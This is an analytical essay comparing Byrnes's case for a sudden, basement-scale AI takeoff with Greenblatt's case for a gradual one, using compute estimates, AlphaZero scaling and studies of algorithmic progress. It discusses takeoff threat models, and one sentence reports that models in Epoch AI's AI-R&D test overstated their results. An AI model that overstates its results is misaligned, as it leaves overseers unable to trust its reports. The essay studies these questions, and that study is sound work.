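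Greenblatt estimated about a 10% chance of a sudden jump in capabilities, from a new paradigm or a large algorithmic advance, before AI can fully automate AI research, and about a 20% chance of one at any point before extreme superintelligence. He defined a jump as at least two years' worth of overall progress, perhaps a 400-fold increase in effective compute. Such a jump could happen inside a giant company and need not reach superintelligence, so these figures are not estimates of how likely Byrnes's scenario is.

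His 65% for LLMs assumes AGI before 2035. It refers to the point when AI fully automates AI research, and it includes LLMs with further training on long tasks. He could hardly imagine going below 30% or above 90%. He expected takeoff to last from six months to a few years, with some chance of about a decade.

Greenblatt also counted the huge investment in AI as evidence for a gradual takeoff. People who expected a gradual takeoff had reason to predict this investment, while the basement scenario implies almost nothing about it. He thought this should shift the odds by a factor of about two, so someone who had been 90% sure of a sudden takeoff would still be 82% sure.

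### The AlphaZero calculation

Byrnes had used AlphaZero to argue that a program as good as a skilled human needs little more work to become far better than any human. Greenblatt estimated how much more compute that improvement would take. He measured skill in standard deviations (SD) above the median Go player, and put a skilled player at 2 SD and a strongly superhuman program at 7.5 SD.

Greenblatt estimated the rate of improvement from AlphaGo Zero, an earlier program that also learned by playing against itself. Between hours 15 and 40 of one training run, it climbed from roughly the level of the world's 1,000th-best player to somewhat above the best. It gained about 1.9 SD from a little under three times the compute, or about 4 SD per tenfold increase. Greenblatt suspected that the true rate was lower, because comparing two moments in a single run can overstate progress. He used a range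 of 2 to 4 SD per tenfold increase for AlphaZero. For AI in general, he expected only about 1.2 SD at the point where it matches top humans.

The program has to gain 5.5 SD. If each tenfold increase in compute adds *r* SD, it needs 10^(5.5/*r*) times as much compute. The last two columns of the table assume that reaching the skilled-human level takes Byrnes's 2 × 10²² FLOP, and use the mid-2025 price of compute.

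| SD gained per tenfold increase | Compute multiplied by | Total training compute | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 | 5 × 10²³ FLOP | $300,000 |
| 2 | 560 | 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | $7.5 million |
| 1.2 | 38,000 | 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP | $500 million |

Greenblatt rounded his own answer to between 30 and 300 times, so his upper figure is about half of what 2 SD implies. The choice of rate matters much more than the rounding. At 2 or 4 SD, a modest company could pay for the whole climb, and the calculation barely weakens Byrnes's argument if he is right about the cost of reaching human level. At 1.2 SD, the last training run would use almost 40 times as much compute as GPT-4's, and only a very rich organization could afford it. A small group would have to do research to find better algorithms instead.

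Greenblatt's low rate resembles his estimate for LLMs, which he thought gained about 1 SD per tenfold increase in effective compute. He said the rate might rise to 4–6 SD around AGI, since making a human brain ten times larger might add about 4 SD of IQ. At that rate, AI could pass through the human range in months or even weeks.

Byrnes replied with a different comparison, which he called imperfect. He likened LLMs to the older Go programs, which played quite well, and the new paradigm to AlphaGo and its successors. Greenblatt answered that this comparison favors his side, because it suggests that LLMs will automate a good deal of human work first and that a new paradigm will then overtake the best humans over a year or two, using vast computing resources. AlphaGo itself came from DeepMind, which Google owned, rather than from a small independent team.

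### Evolution's separate steps

A commenter defended Greenblatt's view that weaker versions will come first by suggesting that the brain combines some 20 innovations, each useful as soon as it evolved. The commenter admitted that a single innovation might still supply most of the value.

One person answered with a comparison to a steam engine, which may not run until its last part is in place. The same person suggested that rat brains might already contain every fundamental insight. If so, evolution spent the time between rats and humans on problems such as supplying a larger brain with blood. Engineers could skip those problems by changing one number and buying more GPUs.

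Neither side can show how many innovations there are. Even if there are 20, the argument from evolution makes it likely that partial versions will work, but not that anyone will want them. Each of evolution's steps only had to improve on the animal before it, whereas a new AI product has to compete with LLMs. A learning algorithm with five of the 20 innovations might be good enough to keep a fish alive but still be worthless to a company that can use an LLM instead.

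### How well Byrnes's replies work

Byrnes's main reply is that a brain-like AI will be almost superintelligent by the time it does anything important that LLMs cannot do better and more cheaply. The commenter who raised the 20 innovations asked why there should be a lot of work before that point and very little after it. Part of the answer is that as LLMs improve, a rival has to do more before it impresses anybody, and will have less left to learn when it does. This supports Byrnes's estimate of the remaining research, but it weakens his prediction that the world will look much like today's, because very capable LLMs would already have changed it.

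The reply also works best if one kind of AI is better than another at everything, but the early version Greenblatt describes is better at some tasks and worse at others. An AI that could learn an unfamiliar job in a few weeks would attract buyers and the notice of competitors, even if it wrote worse essays than an LLM.

Another commenter agreed with Greenblatt that the technology would improve gradually but thought its usefulness might still jump. Where mistakes have serious consequences, people have to check an AI's work until the AI is almost perfectly reliable, at which point they can stop. Smooth technical improvement could therefore look abrupt to the rest of the economy, but developers would expect the jump.

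Byrnes illustrates imitation by imagining Alice, who has a module in her brain that makes her repeat whatever she has heard Bob say in the same situation. He expects this to hinder her learning, because predicting what Bob would say is useful to her only if she does not have to say it herself. Greenblatt replied that LLMs do more than the module does, since training on miscellaneous computer code improves them in many other contexts. He did not care whether people called this imitation or prediction, since the important question for takeoff is whether developers can somehow use human data to get a better AI earlier.

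Byrnes's example does not rule that out. His distinction allows for learning to predict people, and developers could leave the new algorithm unchanged and let it consult an LLM. He can still argue that if imitation keeps the combined system at the level of an LLM, his claim about the last stretch of research is unaffected. But he would have to show that every useful combination stays at that level, and the story of Alice and Bob is too simple to show this.

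Byrnes has a stronger answer to the thousandfold efficiency gap. He expects researchers to make their algorithms efficient while they are still testing toy models, as he says some already do. Most of the improvement that Greenblatt expects to take years would then happen before the AI did anything impressive. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Byrnes argues that, within a paradigm, machine learning researchers usually quickly approach the best efficiency that their data and hardware allow. The opposing view is that thousands of person-years of research uncover many improvements that together make an enormous difference. Byrnes thinks the history of LLMs weakly favors his view. He also expects cheap training runs to let researchers test new ideas much faster than LLM developers can.

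The efficiency work could come first, but small experiments may not be enough to complete it. The research group MIT FutureTech found that most of the past decade's gains in the efficiency of pre-training, the first stage of building an LLM, came from innovations that help more as training runs get bigger. If brain-like algorithms behave similarly, tests on a few chips will not show which ones are best.

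Even if the algorithm is efficient early on, a large company could run a published version on far more chips than its inventors have. Byrnes's argument depends on large companies ignoring the algorithm until it is too late. They may well ignore it while it solves only toy problems, but a surprising result could change their minds, and trying it with a hundred times the computation a human brain does in a lifetime would cost about $20 million.

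## Evidence on the three main disagreements

### How much compute a human-level learner needs

Estimates of the computing power needed for human-level learning usually start with the brain, because it is the only human-level learner anybody can measure. Joe Carlsmith's report *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* estimates how often signals cross synapses, the connections between neurons. He assumes 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each carrying an average of 0.1 to 1 signals per second, for a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ crossings per second. If each crossing takes 1 to 100 FLOP, matching the brain would take 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second.

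Byrnes uses the low end of this range in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). He thinks the evidence favors 10¹⁴ synapses, and he assumes one FLOP per crossing because, on one plausible account, a synapse's computation amounts to a few simple logical operations. This gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. The RTX 4090, a high-end gaming card of the time, performs 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP per second.

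Byrnes considers even 10¹⁴ generous, because it estimates the computation needed to imitate neurons, and running their algorithm directly would take less. Similarly, a laptop can multiply two numbers far faster directly than by simulating a pocket calculator transistor by transistor. Byrnes's real example is the Super Nintendo of 1990, which ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer who wanted to reproduce it perfectly struggled to do so on a 3-gigahertz PC, a thousand times as fast, although rougher imitations had run the same games well enough on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s. On these grounds, Byrnes would cut the brain estimate by perhaps a factor of 100, though he says he is not justifying that number.

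Byrnes gave a 75% chance that one gaming PC with an RTX 4090 could run a human-level AI at human speed. At the time, the median estimate from 108 forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus was 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, about 3,000 times his upper figure, even though their AI had to pass an easier test. But Byrnes's 75% applies three years after the method becomes widely known, so it is weak evidence against Greenblatt's objection, which concerns the inefficient versions that come first. To argue for a sudden takeoff from this estimate, Byrnes also needs his separate claim that researchers will do most of the efficiency work early.

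Byrnes estimates that training the AI from scratch would take a thousandth of GPT-4's training compute. That is 2 × 10²² FLOP, or about 7.6 years on one RTX 4090 at full speed. He has said that a single gaming GPU might need "many months", but finishing in a year would require training with about an eighth of that compute. Ten H100s, at roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each, would need a little over three weeks. In practice, large training runs operate well below their chips' peak speed. A commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* reports that Meta got about 40% of peak speed when it trained Llama 3.1. At that rate the ten H100s would need about eight weeks, which a small group could still easily afford.

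Byrnes thinks training brain-like AI will take little compute because human learning does. Raising a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times the brain computation of one year of the engineer's work. Holden Karnofsky, extrapolating from LLMs, suggested that the same ratio for AI might be several hundred million. For an AI that runs at 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, a ratio of 20 means about 6 × 10²² FLOP of training, and a ratio of 300 million means about 10³⁰. Byrnes has no firm explanation for the difference, except that the algorithms are different. He mentions one proposal, that a network as large as the brain ought to learn for millions of years and that people stop early only because they die. He doubts that this explains most of the difference, partly because he is not convinced that the brain's memory is so large.

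Critics challenge Byrnes most on memory. At one byte per synapse, 100 trillion synapses would need 100 terabytes, while an RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes. Byrnes answers that the brain stores much less than its synapses could hold. He guesses that about a tenth of the cortex stores the sort of information also found in an LLM, such as vocabulary and celebrity gossip. He thinks GPT-3 would compress to about 100 gigabytes and holds perhaps 100 times as much of this information as any person. That would put about one gigabyte in that tenth of the cortex and about ten in the whole cortex. He rounds this to at most 100 billion bits, or 12.5 gigabytes. As a check, a person who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would end up with about the same amount.

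In June 2024, Byrnes called this figure shaky after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorized at least 9,000 books nearly word for word. Storing that much text might take 3 gigabytes or substantially more. Byrnes now prefers a limit of about 100 gigabytes and says this hardly changes his conclusions. However, 100 gigabytes would not fit in an RTX 4090's own memory, though it would fit on two H100s.

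Jacob Cannell, another LessWrong writer, accepts the figure of 10¹⁴ synaptic events a second but denies that a GPU could handle them with so little computation. GPUs reach their advertised speeds on dense grids of numbers, but the brain's connections are sparse and most are silent at any moment. A GPU running a brain-like network as a dense grid would also process the missing and silent connections, which Cannell estimates would take 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. It would also have to fetch the connection strengths from memory, at a rate he estimates at 10¹⁴ bytes a second. An RTX 4090 can move only 10¹², so running one brain would take 100 cards.

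If the same thousandfold waste applied to training, it would exactly cancel Byrnes's saving over GPT-4. The table shows how much difference this makes. Its middle row uses a rough estimate, taken from the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*, of the computation in a human lifetime. All the times assume that the chips run at full speed.

| Assumption | Training compute | One RTX 4090 | Ten H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
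| Byrnes's estimate | 2 × 10²² FLOP | 7.6 years | 3 weeks |
| One human lifetime | 3 × 10²³ FLOP | 115 years | 11 months |
| Byrnes's estimate with Cannell's thousandfold waste | 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 7,600 years | 63 years |

Byrnes replies that engineers will not copy the brain's wiring. If what a person knows fits in 10 gigabytes, an RTX 4090 can read all of it 100 times a second, and he doubts that thinking requires reading that much. People often need a hint before they remember something, which suggests that most of their knowledge is inactive at any moment. Cannell objects that a compressed network has to do more computation to retrieve what it stores. Byrnes compared GPT-3 with the language areas of the cortex and found that GPT-3 used about a tenth as much computation per "thought". Cannell redid the calculation and found the two roughly equal. Neither result suggests that the brain's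 heavy use of synapses saves much computation.

Spare capacity may reduce the data a brain needs for learning, though. Cannell notes that larger networks generally learn more from each example, and that the brain's language areas learn from several hundred times less text than GPT-3 did. Byrnes has partly conceded this, and now thinks spare capacity helps a brain keep track of huge numbers of unlikely hypotheses until the evidence favors one. He guesses that this accounts for less than 1% of the brain's activity. But it is a reason to expect learning to need more memory than thinking does, and a takeoff in a basement requires learning that uses few computing resources.

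A working model of a small piece of cortex would settle most of the disagreement. If it learned as well as the real tissue, researchers could count its operations and measure how far its memory compresses. A direct demonstration would be an AI that starts from random parameters, trains with about 10²² FLOP and then learns unfamiliar jobs as people do. If Byrnes is right, there would be little time left to act after such a demonstration.

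### A few large ideas or many small ones

A new paradigm that starts out a thousand times less efficient than the brain could catch up quickly if one or two ideas close most of the gap, but Greenblatt's slower schedule is more likely if it takes hundreds of small improvements. Algorithmic progress is best documented for LLMs. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better algorithms had reduced the compute needed to pre-train a language model to a given level of performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023.

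Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues at MIT FutureTech tried to find out where the gain came from in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They took a small modern Transformer, swapped out one improvement at a time, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same score. Most of the improvements individually cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, they cut it by a factor of 7.9, including the switch to the Transformer from the LSTM, an older network design. Multiplying the separate results would have given 21.7, so the improvements overlap. Including published estimates for things they did not test, such as better data, raised the total to about 76.

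That left a factor of almost 300 to explain. They then trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and found that the Transformer's advantage grows with compute. It was about 8-fold at an easy performance target and 29-fold at a harder one. Extrapolating the trend to the compute budgets of 2023 gives a 352-fold advantage. Another factor of 3.7 comes from a 2022 correction to how developers divide compute between model size and data, which also matters more in bigger runs. Improvements that help equally at every scale contribute a factor of only 2.6. Multiplied together, these factors come to about 3,360, which leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained.

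The figure of 352 is extrapolated from very small models to runs of about 10²² FLOP, and it is sensitive to how well LSTMs scale, which few people have studied. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference in scaling by 25% in each direction, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the progress the researchers could explain.

Byrnes draws on this work in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. He estimates that, apart from the Transformer itself and the choice of good settings for it, better learning algorithms have made training only about ten times more efficient since 2018, or roughly 30% a year. He checks this against nanochat, a small language model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Training nanochat costs $73, and it matches GPT-2, which cost OpenAI about $43,000 to train in 2019. Byrnes suggests how the 600-fold fall might break down:

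6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (better learning algorithms) × 2.5 (software tuned to the chips) × 8 (better data) = 600

On this account, hardware and data explain a factor of 48, and all the programmers' changes to the model and its software explain a factor of 12.5. Only the hardware factor comes from a measured trend. Byrnes guessed the rest to see whether his story could fit, and other splits would also fit.

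Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year. Byrnes suspects that this counts some hardware gains twice, though he says it feels odd to correct Amodei when he has never trained an LLM. One commenter objected that developers have introduced more than 40 improvements and that Gundlach's group tested only a handful. The commenter said that Muon, a newer method for adjusting a network during training, alone roughly doubles efficiency. Gundlach replied that the study covers only the period to 2023. The same commenter pointed out that DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, matched open models from 2023 on one benchmark with about a tenth of the compute, although DeepMind had published no obvious reason. Byrnes thinks the reason could be data, since Gopher trained on about 4 million books.

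Even if Byrnes has the numbers right, they support only part of his case. One design change supplied 72% of the explained progress (on a logarithmic scale), which favors the view that a few large ideas account for most progress. But he also argues that researchers quickly get close to the best efficiency their hardware allows. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the Transformer was already about 77 times as efficient as the LSTM at 2017 compute budgets, so researchers had been getting far less from their hardware than it allowed. Byrnes can call the Transformer a paradigm shift, which his rule exempts. But then the first brain-like algorithm might be like the LSTM, with an improvement comparable to the Transformer still to come.

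The same results also support the view that compute drives progress. If an idea improves efficiency 8-fold in a small run and 352-fold in a large one, then anyone who tracks efficiency over time can mistake the effect of buying more chips for better algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that, at around 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of algorithmic progress may have improved efficiency only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain from hardware. They conclude that large developers have benefited far more than small ones, and that the best ideas may look unremarkable, or even harmful, until someone tries them at scale.

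*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, applies this to the question of whether AI could improve itself explosively on a fixed stock of chips. Past progress at constant compute was slower than it appeared, with efficiency doubling about every 13 months instead of every 7 or 8, which is a reason to expect less from software alone. But each new level of compute may reveal ideas that nobody could have noticed before, so past progress may be a poor guide. Forethought concludes that the finding can support either side, depending on one's other beliefs.

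A legal limit on the size of training runs would stay effective for longer than people thought, because algorithmic progress would take longer to make it obsolete. Suppressing research while compute keeps growing would work less well, since even a crude Transformer would beat an LSTM so decisively at today's scale that somebody would soon notice. The limit would still restrain Byrnes's brain-like algorithm if it gains from scale as the Transformer did, but not if it works on a few chips.

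Researchers could settle the historical question by training a 2018 design and a 2026 design on identical data, using several amounts of compute up to that of real LLMs. For takeoff, they would need to measure a brain-like algorithm's performance over the same range of compute. Strong results with little compute, and little gain from adding more, would support Byrnes's view. If performance was poor with little compute but improved steeply with more, whoever owns the most chips would have the advantage.

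### Whether LLMs will get there first

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes predicts that LLMs will never pass his test of building a billion-dollar company without human help, no matter what training or software their developers add. He considers LLMs the same class of research aid as PyTorch, a standard software library for building neural networks.

Byrnes had used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem that billions of dollars might not solve. Seventeen months later, an LLM helped to prove it. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's model Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean community certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification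 of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge as saying that he guided the approach until Claude outpaced him near the end.

LLMs have also improved quickly at ordinary paid work. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) measures how often AI agents' work on real freelance projects is at least as good as a professional's. In October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*).

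The models did much worse when asked to invent something closer to what Byrnes has in mind. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, let models run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments and asked them to come up with a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models that already knew about the method did better but still did not fully solve the task.

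The comparison with PyTorch no longer describes what LLMs do in mathematics. The proof also weakens Byrnes's use of the Riemann hypothesis as an example of how long an idea can go undiscovered. If LLMs can now find such ideas, they might also find the brain's algorithm, probably at one of the big AI companies.

None of this passes his test, however. The Riemann hypothesis came with an exact statement and a mechanical way to check a proof, and in a freelance project the client has already decided what is worth doing. A founder has to make that decision repeatedly for years, often with no clear sign of whether the last choice was a good one. Epoch AI's task falls in between, since the models could run experiments but had to devise the method themselves, and neither came close to the human method. Epoch AI published those scores in early October, though, and they cover only two models that had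 not seen the answer.

As of August 2026, Byrnes still held that people can figure things out over long periods in a way that LLMs never will. He contrasted LLMs with AlphaZero, which surpassed centuries of human knowledge of Go after only three days of training. Experts could use ideas they already had to follow the mathematical results that LLMs had produced by then. But Byrnes admitted that he found it hard to predict what LLMs will fail to do because of this limit, and he was sure only of extreme predictions, such as that they will not colonize the galaxy. This makes his view difficult to refute without a full test of it.

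An LLM that built a billion-dollar company unaided would refute Byrnes's claim that LLMs never will. No failure can prove that claim, but there would be strong evidence for it if developers kept adding compute for several years and LLMs still could not run a long project alone, even as they went on solving well-defined problems. A version of Epoch AI's experiment could show sooner who will find the next paradigm. If LLMs that had never seen the Transformer could invent something as good, there would be little reason to expect people to discover its successor without the help of LLMs.
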